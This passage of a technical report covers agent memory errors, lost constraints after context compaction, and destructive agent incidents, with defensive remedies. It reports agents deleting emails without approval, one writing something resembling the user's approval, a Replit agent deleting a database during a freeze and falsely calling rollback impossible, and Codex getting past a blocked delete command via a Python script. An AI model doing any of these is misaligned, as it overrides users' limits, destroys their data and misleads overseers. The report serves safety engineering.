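| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
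| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Some of these choices were not clearly wrong. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, it might be reasonable to infer that the tool could still be broken.

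Lessons from lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% of the time with an irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs to change. The log also contains evidence against the worse tool.

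The lesson affected the models' choices only in combination with the reported failure. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had just succeeded, models chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The experiment didn't test a second note of the failure without advice, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of repeating the bad news.

In the three harmful examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and the reader applied this to the start of the next run. Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised staying with the better tool.

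The simpler change to the instructions added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, not to treat one outcome as proof, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other change used a single instruction for both successes and failures and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. It worked better on average, but neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so the results don't show whether these instructions would make an agent slower to notice a tool that had really broken.

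A security test might miss this weakness. Kimi K3 never obeyed the order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but lessons from chance failures misled both models.

### Faulty records that look like evidence

A record can also be wrong about what happened, and an agent that consults it will then find support for its mistake. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about long conversations that include pictures. In 133 cases, they replaced a fact with a plausible but wrong value. For comparison, they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

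The assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly after the false value and 2% after the reordering. In 97% of those wrong answers, it quoted the altered record as evidence. The error rate was 12% when the correct fact survived elsewhere in memory and 71% when it did not.

Jiang and colleagues then had the model that built the memory look for the fault. The model lists the facts needed to answer the question and looks for each one in the records it retrieved, then in the rest of memory, then in earlier versions of the records. If a fact is missing or wrong in all three places, the model rewrites the record from the original conversation.

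False values were hard to trace even with this method. When the model was not told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. When told, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer. Within five rounds, though, it traced the error to the writing of the record in 57% of cases. On a benchmark without planted errors, where the model was not told which answers were wrong, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of 1,244 right answers to wrong ones.

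The experiments used fairly small Qwen models, so stronger models may be better at spotting a false record. But if every record and earlier version contains the same wrong value, no model can find the error from its memory alone. Finding it requires the original source or other outside evidence.

### What to store, mark and discard

Together, these findings suggest a procedure for an agent's memory:

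1. Save what happened in each run, meaning the actions, the raw results and the outcome, along with who or what judged the outcome.
2. Mark every entry with its source, and link anything the agent inferred or summarised to the original text.
3. Save a list of the memory items that were in the agent's context during each run.
4. Write guidance for the task at hand from these records, and discard it afterwards. Keep a rule only if a person or an independent test has confirmed it, and store the conditions under which it holds.
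5. When an entry turns out to be wrong, correct it from its source. Then use the lists from step 3 to find the runs it may have influenced, and leave them out when writing new guidance.

The marks in step 2 should distinguish what the agent observed from what it concluded. These entries show how that could work:

| Entry | Source | Support | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export tool returned an error on 3 May | Tool output | One run | Keep |
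| The user wants reports in French | User's message | Stated once | Keep until the user changes it |
| The export tool is unreliable | Agent's inference | One failure | Discard after the task |
| Alex has received the question | Agent's own report | None | Check before relying on it |

The program that selects memories can use these marks to leave out unsupported inferences, which is safer than relying on the model to give them less weight. The wording of a label may also matter, since the model in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment was overconfident only in answers labelled as its own.

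One failure should seldom change a rule that rests on hundreds of runs, but repeated failures are a reason to investigate. If a tool still works 85% of the time, the chance that three given runs in a row all fail is about 1 in 300. An agent that sees three failures in a row should test whether the tool has changed before it records that the tool is bad.

Within a session, a builder can remove wrong answers from the context or restart from the last state that an outside check confirmed. A restart helps only if the fault does not come back with the restored material. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

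### Testing an agent by editing its history

Ordinary logs can't show whether past errors cause new ones, because hard tasks produce both. A builder can find out by changing the history and keeping the next task the same.

To test for self-conditioning, a developer can make three copies of each session, in which none, a quarter or half of the agent's earlier answers are wrong, and compare performance on the next step. The copies should have the same length and format. With 200 sessions per version, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If accuracy is also lower after the error-free history than after a shorter one, that difference comes from length.

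A test of stored lessons should compare four memory items: a lesson from a chance failure, a lesson from a success, an irrelevant fact, and a statement of the failure without advice. Nakayashiki recommends the last as the next control, because it separates the effect of bad advice from the effect of seeing the failure again. The builder should also run the test with a tool that has really stopped working, to check that a cautious agent still switches to another tool.

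For factual records, the builder can change one value and check whether the agent notices. As a control, the builder can reorder the sentences and leave the values unchanged. Running the test with and without a second source of the fact shows how much the agent depends on a single record.

### Where memory still helps

Despite these risks, agents with a memory usually did better than agents without one. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's comparison, agents that kept only raw runs or only inferred rules beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations. Keeping both was less reliable, and with Llama 4 Scout it reduced success on the science tasks from 9.4% to 7.2%.

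Correct rules can help an agent substantially. In a test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is only about one task, so the test is stronger evidence that correct rules help than that incorrect ones harm.

A rule approved by a stronger model may still not be worth keeping, because even a sound rule can distract an agent that already has better material for the task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 screened new rules for a shopping agent that stored only rules, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved rules to the system that used temporary guidance, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

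The case for memory is strongest when similar tasks recur and something outside the agent checks the results. Both were true in these benchmarks, which tell the agent whether it succeeded. An agent that writes reports or gives advice may never get that feedback, so its builder should test it on new tasks with and without memory, and have someone other than the agent judge the results.

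## Shortening an agent's working history without losing what it needs

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours fills this window with messages, command output and file contents. The software running the agent then usually replaces this history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary. Although keeping a long history can carry old errors forward, shortening it can lose correct information that the agent still needs.

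In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in most similar agents, compaction works like this:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history as the agent works.
2. When the count passes a threshold, the software sends the whole history to a language model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
3. The summary takes the place of the history, and the agent continues from it.
4. At the next compaction, the model summarises the previous summary together with whatever the agent has done since.

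Many agents keep the old text in storage, but summarizing it again for every request would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 at July 2026 prices and take about 26 minutes.

Compaction is therefore a self-blinding loop that designers build in on purpose. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. The model must make it before knowing the next request, and anything it omits leaves no visible gap. Pi, a program for running coding agents, notifies the agent that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation, but not what the summary left out.

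*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that had three candidate answers to a question and had partly verified one of them, Tom. The summary of its history listed only the other two, so the agent investigated those and never returned to Tom, who was the right answer. Its later steps were all consistent with the summary, so there was no sign of an error. About 90% of the compaction failures in the paper's tests were omissions like this one.

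### How much a summary has to contain

Tirmazi and colleagues describe a single compaction as a game. In the Context Selection Game, the compactor keeps some of the items in the history, up to a fixed total size. In the Context Generation Game, it can write any message up to a fixed length. In both games a query arrives only afterwards, and the answer has to come from what the compactor kept or wrote.

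They prove that the shortest message a compactor can send while keeping errors below a chosen limit is as long as the shortest message in a well-understood computer science problem. In that problem, one person has some data, a second has a question about it, and the first can send the second only one message. The proof is short because the two situations are the same, with the compactor as the sender and the later model call as the receiver.

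Suppose an agent records which 200 packages a software project uses, out of about a million (2²⁰) that exist. A user may later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could contain only one package, which could be any of the million, so a summary that always gives the right answer must identify the whole set of 200. This takes at least about 2,750 bits, more than two-thirds of the 4,000 bits in a plain list of 20-bit names.

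Writing a new message can sometimes take less space than keeping parts of the old text. For example, if there are 1,024 possible items and each name takes 10 bits, keeping the names can take 10,240 bits. A new message with one yes-or-no mark for each possible item takes 1,024 bits.

The theorem shows how much information a summary must hold, but not whether a language model can write such a summary. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses to compact and telling it that later questions would only ask whether a given address was on the list. After compacting the list, it got 50.5% to 55.5% of the answers wrong across three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, would have got about 32% wrong using the same number of bits.

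An arbitrary list is an extreme case because there is little in it to summarise. The bounds don't apply if the agent can reread the stored history. They also can't explain the loss of a rule such as "don't delete anything yet", which would easily fit in a summary.

### Rules that disappear

Users often attach a condition to a task, such as asking to see a message before the agent sends it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such conditions side constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. After news reports of an agent that deleted a user's emails, they tested an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to".

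Compaction took place once the history passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers made 20 such runs and continued each one five times with a different prompt, such as "keep going", that did not authorise deletion. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but the agent deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100 continued sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint and in 28 of the 75 where it had not.

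Repeating the constraint after the summary lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

To measure the loss more widely, they wrote 15 constraints, such as using metric units or never opening a certain folder. They added each one to the first user message of 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens, which gave 750 cases for each compactor in each of three settings. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. These are some of the results:

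| Compactor | Tool use | Online research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general instruction | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, template with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general instruction | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, template with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

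The average over all compactors and settings was 17%. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer and longer histories, it was about 6%. The chat results may be too pessimistic, because the researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a compactor could easily take an instruction from the first one as finished. But most compactors also lost nearly all the constraints in the research histories, which were continuous. In a further test with 126 real constraints from software issues, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

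Shorter histories lost less, and up to about 90% of constraints survived in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. One likely reason is that models write summaries of similar length however much they read. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, found that summaries averaged 981 tokens for a history of about 2,000 tokens (48% of its length) and 3,015 for one of about 98,000 (3%). Asking for a very detailed summary barely changed this, and repeated summaries of the same history differed in length and content.

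Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents broke a rule after compaction. Agents based on seven models received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule while they could see it, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Across the compacted histories Chen checked, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of those it dropped.

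### Why task scores can stay the same

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

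The same study found that summaries do drop constraints. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

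Both findings can hold because an agent can often recover what it needs for the task. If a summary omits what a half-written program does, the agent can read the code again. But the code doesn't show that the user banned internet access, so the agent can't recover that rule from its files once it is gone from the context. Losing the rule may not change the task score, because the score mainly measures the finished product.

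Real coding sessions show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues took 269 constraints from 44 sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the constraints about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The overall figure is far higher than 17% partly because more than a third of these constraints described features. The sessions also used different models, and users did not state every constraint in the first message.

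The inbox experiment and Chen's tests provide evidence that losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour. The benchmark runs don't show that losing a rule made agents cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

### Five ways to handle a full context

| Method | How it decides what stays | Can the agent get the rest back? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A model decides before the next request | Only from files or by repeating work |
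| Selective eviction | Fixed rules remove the least useful parts | Only from files or by repeating work |
| Full history on disk | A model writes a summary, and the original stays searchable | Yes, if it looks |
| Separate store for constraints | The software keeps rules outside the summary | Rules never leave the context |
| Checked summary | A judge compares the summary with the agent's next steps | Only before the summary takes over |

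None of the alternatives that Salle and colleagues tried scored higher on tasks than ordinary summaries, and cheaper versions sometimes scored lower. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change.

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) propose a form of selective eviction that never removes a user's message. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action and names the exploration that each action relied on. When space runs out, the software removes old actions first, because their results are already in the files. An agent using this method worked through 89 tasks in one session and solved 68.25% of them, against 68.40% for agents that started each task afresh. Because the tasks were independent, the result shows that old material did no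 harm, but not that the method preserves what later work needs. The method also depends on the agent's labels being right.

Keeping the full history on disk makes recovery possible, but the agent has to detect that something is missing. *LCM* (2026) stores every message unchanged and gives the agent search tools, but can't guarantee that it will use them. When Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file, the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same as with a plain summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that selects from the archive for the agent when a new request arrives. This avoids the central difficulty in the theory because the software selects after the request is known.

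The best-supported way to preserve constraints is to store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting constraint to a list, which the software added after every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. In the chat setting, asking for constraints to be preserved in the summary instruction kept at most 38%. With the list, agents chose the compliant option of two in 93% to 96% of cases, compared with about 54% with the summary alone and 59% to 71% with the full history, where the constraint was stated once at the start.

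The small model reads only user messages, so the list would omit a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. The published procedure also adds constraints to the list without removing any, so a builder would need a way to cancel "don't delete anything" once the user gives permission.

The Slipstream system checks the summary before relying on it. While one model call writes the summary, the agent takes a few more steps with its full history. A judge then compares the summary with those steps and repairs the summary if the steps relied on something missing from it. In one example, an agent had to remove a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere. The agent's next steps with its full history would have exposed this mistake.

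Slipstream raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. Running the two processes in parallel without the judge gave almost no gain, so the improvement came from the judge's check. But the models were small, and the coding agents compacted their histories at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The judge is also given only about two to four further steps, so it could easily miss the loss of a rule the agent won't need for another hour.

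These experiments used different models and tasks, so the five methods can't be ranked by comparing their results. Together they support using an ordinary summary for progress on the task, keeping lasting rules in a separate store, and saving the full history on disk. In Chen's tests, storing the rules separately took only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Operators can also put rules they know in advance in the system message, a block of instructions that many frameworks keep unchanged. Compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there. A check like Slipstream's is worth adding where a mistake would waste a lot of work.

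None of this is enough for actions that can't be undone, since agents in the inbox experiment sometimes deleted emails even when the constraint was still in their context. The deletion tool had no approval step. A tool that can't run until the user approves the action would block unapproved actions even if the summary left out the constraint.

### A short test for operators

The test needs a copy of the agent's tools in which nothing is really sent or deleted.

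1. Take 20 recorded sessions that are long enough to trigger compaction. Add a rule to the first user message of each, such as "Show me every email before you send it."
2. Have the usual compactor summarise each session three times, because summaries vary, and count how many of the 60 contain the rule.
3. Ask the agent for something that would naturally break the rule, such as telling Sarah that the user will be late. Do this with the full history, with each summary, and with each summary followed by the rule.
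4. Continue several of the sessions through ten more compactions and repeat the request.

If the agent breaks the rule only when it has just the summary, keeping the rule in a separate store should fix the problem. If it also breaks the rule with the full history, the history is too long for it to follow the rule reliably, and compacting earlier or repeating the rule may help. If it still breaks the rule when the rule comes right after the summary, the tool itself needs an approval step.

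Even with no violations in 60 independent runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 5%. Summaries of the same session are not fully independent, so 60 of them would leave more uncertainty.

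## Protecting the logs, files and other state an agent will need

An agent that loses a detail through compaction can often recover it by rereading a file, if the file still exists. But an agent that runs commands can delete the file, overwrite the log of its own work, or destroy a database along with its backups. These self-blinding loops outside the agent's context usually happen by accident, because the agent is wrong about what is on the disk or server. Agents that destroy records to hide something from their overseers are a different problem, since they might also work around safeguards meant for accidents.

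### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to another folder. The AI Incident Database carries a retelling of his post-mortem, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). Together with the session extracts that other programmers discussed, it gives this sequence:

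1. The agent noted that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
2. It ran the command to create the folder. According to Gupta, the command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It ran a command to move everything into the new folder.
4. It found the subfolders still in the old place and tried to move them separately.
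5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent could not find the files either, and reported that it had lost his data.

According to this account, the agent was wrong about the disk's contents from step 2 onward. Every later command relied on a folder that existed only in the agent's history. The leftover subfolders at step 4 were a sign that something had not gone as expected, but the agent treated them as unfinished work.

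How the files disappeared is less certain. Gupta says that when Windows is told to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it treats the folder's name as a new name for the file. Each file would then have taken the same name and replaced the one before it, leaving only the last. Programmers disputed this in a Hacker News thread that frontpage mirrors. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another that the session showed no leftover file with the new name. Microsoft also documents that the move command asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script, and the agent may or may not have used one.

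Whichever explanation is right, listing the parent folder after step 2 would have shown whether the new folder existed before any files were moved. But the new folder was meant to be outside the project folder, and the agent reported that its security settings kept it from searching there, so it was moving the only copy of the files to a place it could not read. An agent in that position should copy the files and leave the originals alone, or stop and ask.

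### One record swapped for another

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He described losing its database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) and gave more detail in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. On 26 February 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to add a second website to the same setup. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing one setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

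Grigorev was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any infrastructure. It planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission checks and had already started creating them when he stopped it. He told it to delete only the new duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources.

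The agent unpacked the archive over the current folder, which replaced the state file. It then proposed to finish the clean-up with "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file. This seemed reasonable to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it run. The table shows how his understanding of the state file compared with its contents:

| Moment | What the state file listed | What Grigorev thought it listed |
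|---|---|---|
| Before the first command on the new laptop | Nothing | The production system |
| After he stopped the deployment | New duplicates | New duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The production system | New duplicates |

The picture didn't match the real infrastructure on two occasions. Grigorev caught the first error when he saw the long list of planned resources. There was no sign of the second until the course website stopped loading. By then the database, the network and the load balancers were gone, along with two and a half years of students' work.

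The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) blames for the loss because it left the automation unable to tell what was real, created the duplicates. The loss itself also depended on the agent unpacking the archive. This overwrote the record the agent needed for the task, a state file that listed only the duplicates. If that file had still been in place, the destroy command would have deleted only the duplicates.

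Grigorev does not blame the agent for running a command that he saw and did not stop. He says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command by hand.

### Lost evidence and plain destructive mistakes

Grigorev's case is the clearest example of an agent losing evidence it relied on. Gupta's agent relied on a folder it had not checked. In most other well-known deletions, the agent did something destructive that would have been a mistake regardless of what its records contained.

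In July 2025, a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked when he tried it, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*. The deletion was itself a mistake, and the agent's false report could have led Lemkin to give up on data that still existed.

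In April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. According to the founder's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one call to the hosting provider removed both the database and all the volume-level backups in nine seconds. This was another destructive mistake, made much worse because the same call could also delete the backups.

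Some accidents come from a simple quoting error. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor forum user describes an agent that moved a folder and then tried to delete the empty original. Misplaced quotation marks changed the target to the whole drive, and the command deleted about 200 GB. In *Agent wiped D*, a second user reports the same kind of error after an ordinary deletion failed because a program was still running.

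These reports show how a loss can occur, but not how often such accidents happen. People publish disasters but seldom publish the sessions in which an agent moved files and nothing went wrong. The reports also don't give the total number of sessions, which we would need to calculate a rate.

### Reading before and after each write

The cheapest safeguard is to look at the target before changing it and again afterwards. The look before confirms that the target exists and is what the agent thinks it is. The look afterwards, called a read-after-write check, confirms that the action did what was intended. For Gupta's files, a careful agent would have:

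1. Counted the files in the old folder.
2. Created the new folder and listed its parent to see that it was there.
3. Copied one file and opened the copy.
4. Copied the rest, and compared the number and sizes of the files in both places.
5. Deleted the originals only after the two matched.

A success message is weaker evidence than inspecting the result, because it shows only that the command ran. A deletion command with a quoting mistake may run exactly as written and still delete the wrong files. Likewise, an agent should check that a folder exists rather than rely on its own earlier statement that it created one.

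Such checks are usually worth making, by value-of-information reasoning. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the folder is missing, and the move would then destroy ten hours of work. The expected loss is 36 seconds of work, and listing a folder takes about one second. If the agent could regenerate the file in a minute, the expected loss would be only 0.06 seconds, so the check would take more time than it saved on average.

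The state can still change between the check and the write. Where the system allows it, the agent can include the condition in its request, such as "close this case if it is still open". The system then does the check and the change together, and rejects the request if the case is no longer open.

### Dry runs that something waits for

A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. It protects state only if the real command waits until a person or an automated check has reviewed the list. Terraform's built-in dry run produced the list of about a hundred resources that alarmed Grigorev, but the agent had permission to continue without him and was already creating resources while he was still taking in the number.

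That judgement is easier with a prediction to compare the plan against. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and, presumably, no deletions. A short script could have compared those numbers with the plan and stopped the run. A dry run before the destroy command would have listed the production database among the resources to be deleted.

Grigorev now has the agent write a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and the cloud service. An agent with enough access could remove that protection, but only by taking an extra, deliberate step.

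Having a second model approve each action is a less certain remedy. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that rejected actions it classed as unsafe. An agent based on GPT-5.4 solved markedly fewer tasks with the reviewer, which made little difference when the agent used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

After an accident, someone has to work out what the agent did, and the agent may need the same information to continue. The log should therefore come from the software that runs the agent's tools, and the agent should have no means of changing it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank the protection of such records on four levels:

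- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry is tied to the one before it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed:** entries also carry digital signatures, so an outsider can check them without trusting the system that wrote them.

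Level 1 provides most of the protection against accidents, because it stops a clean-up script from deleting the log. Level 2 reveals when a script has rewritten old entries. But a hash chain by itself does not reveal missing entries at the end. If a log has 100 entries and the last ten disappear, the remaining 90 still form a valid chain. Orseau and Ring's agents failed to detect this kind of cut in their memories. Storing the number of entries and the latest hash somewhere else makes the cut detectable.

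Strong protection need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 24 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

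A well-protected log can still be useless if it omits a detail needed to explain what happened. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. In Grigorev's case, an entry reading "terraform destroy, completed" would not have explained the loss. The log would also have needed to record which state file was in use and which resources it listed.

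If a log omits details, nobody can add them later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents write, so an investigator can tell which agent wrote what even without a log. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When every agent identifier had been stripped out, it was right only 22% to 24% of the time. The method cannot repair a damaged record or show whether an action broke a rule.

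### Why a retry can be unsafe

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer $40. It sends the request, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid and the reply got lost. The agent's history is the same in both cases. If 30% of such requests have gone through, always retrying will pay 30% of these customers twice, while never retrying will leave the other 70% without a refund.

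The usual solution is to give the refund its own number, say R-17, and have the payment service ignore any further request with that number. The request is then idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once, so the agent can safely retry.

This works only while the agent remembers the number. Suppose it crashes, or compaction drops the number from its context. The refund is still on its to-do list, so it starts again and calls the request R-18. The payment service cannot distinguish this from an intended second refund, and the customer gets $80. The agent therefore has to save the number in a durable log before it sends the request. If it waits for the reply, it could lose the number before recording it.

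Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these mechanisms by replaying 96 recorded language model responses while deliberately causing ten kinds of fault, including crashes and lost replies. Each response proposed an action, such as updating a support ticket. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. The target system kept its own record of every change, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the agent's software had recorded.

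The full version of that software saved each planned action before sending it and gave it a fixed ID that the target recognised. After a failure, it queried the target to find out what had happened. Three simpler versions had none of these features. In the main experiment, actions took effect more than once in 117 of 200 crash-and-replay trials with each simpler version, and in none with the full version.

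A follow-up experiment, which Xu planned after seeing the first results, covered lost and delayed replies. These are the Linux results, out of 100 trials for each version:

| Version | Action took effect more than once | Outcome stayed unclear | Action eventually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Full version that does not ask the target afterwards | 0 | 100 | 0 |
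| Full version | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The middle row explains the paper's title. Fixed identities prevented repeated actions, but the software still couldn't determine whether the first attempt had worked, so it marked the action as unclear and left it unresolved. In the refund example, the customer would never be paid twice, but nobody could tell whether they had been paid at all.

Whether a repeated request took effect also depended on the type of action. With the simpler versions, every request to add an alert or update a ticket took effect twice. Requests to move a case to its next stage never did, because the target checked the case's current stage and rejected the repeat. Some repeats were harmless, since updating a ticket twice with the same text has the same result as updating it once.

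The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows, the median time per action rose by 91 milliseconds, and the slowest 5% of actions took at least 1.3 seconds longer. An extra 91 milliseconds would hardly matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each response from its model, but it might for a system that runs thousands of actions.

The software also did not mark an action as finished unless a record of it was saved. When Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A builder has to decide in advance whether the agent should stop when it can't save a record or continue without one.

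The round numbers in the table come from replaying a few inputs many times. The follow-up used only 12 different cases. The full version avoided repeats better than the simplest one in eight of them and equally well in the other four. Xu built both the software and the target it ran against. The study is good evidence of what each mechanism does, but it does not show how often real agents lose a reply.

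### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Deleting the database behind Grigorev's website also deleted the nightly backups he was counting on. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. To get a faster reply, he had upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

A backup helps only if it survives whatever destroys the original. Suppose a database and its backup each have a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If the usual cause is a command that deletes both, the chance is about 1 in 100, hardly better than having no backup. So an operator should check whether any credentials the agent can use could delete the backup.

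Grigorev now exports a copy every night to storage tied to neither the database nor Terraform, and keeps old versions of the files. He has also moved the Terraform state file to shared storage so that he can't leave it behind when he changes laptops. Because everything is still in one cloud account, an agent with full rights to that account could presumably delete the copies too. He considers separate accounts excessive for a business run by one person, but would use them with a larger team.

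He also tests the backups with a kind of read-after-write check. At about 3 a.m. a program builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a simple query to check that the data are readable, and switches the database off. An accident at 11 p.m. would still destroy 21 hours of changes, so more important data need more frequent backups.

Limiting an agent's access is safer than blocking particular commands. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which someone had blocked the standard command for deleting folders, and OpenAI's Codex wrote a short Python program to delete the folder instead. This is an anecdote, but any filter that recognises commands by their wording has the same weakness. An agent without credentials for the production system can't get around that restriction by writing the command differently.

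### Rewinding the agent and its files together

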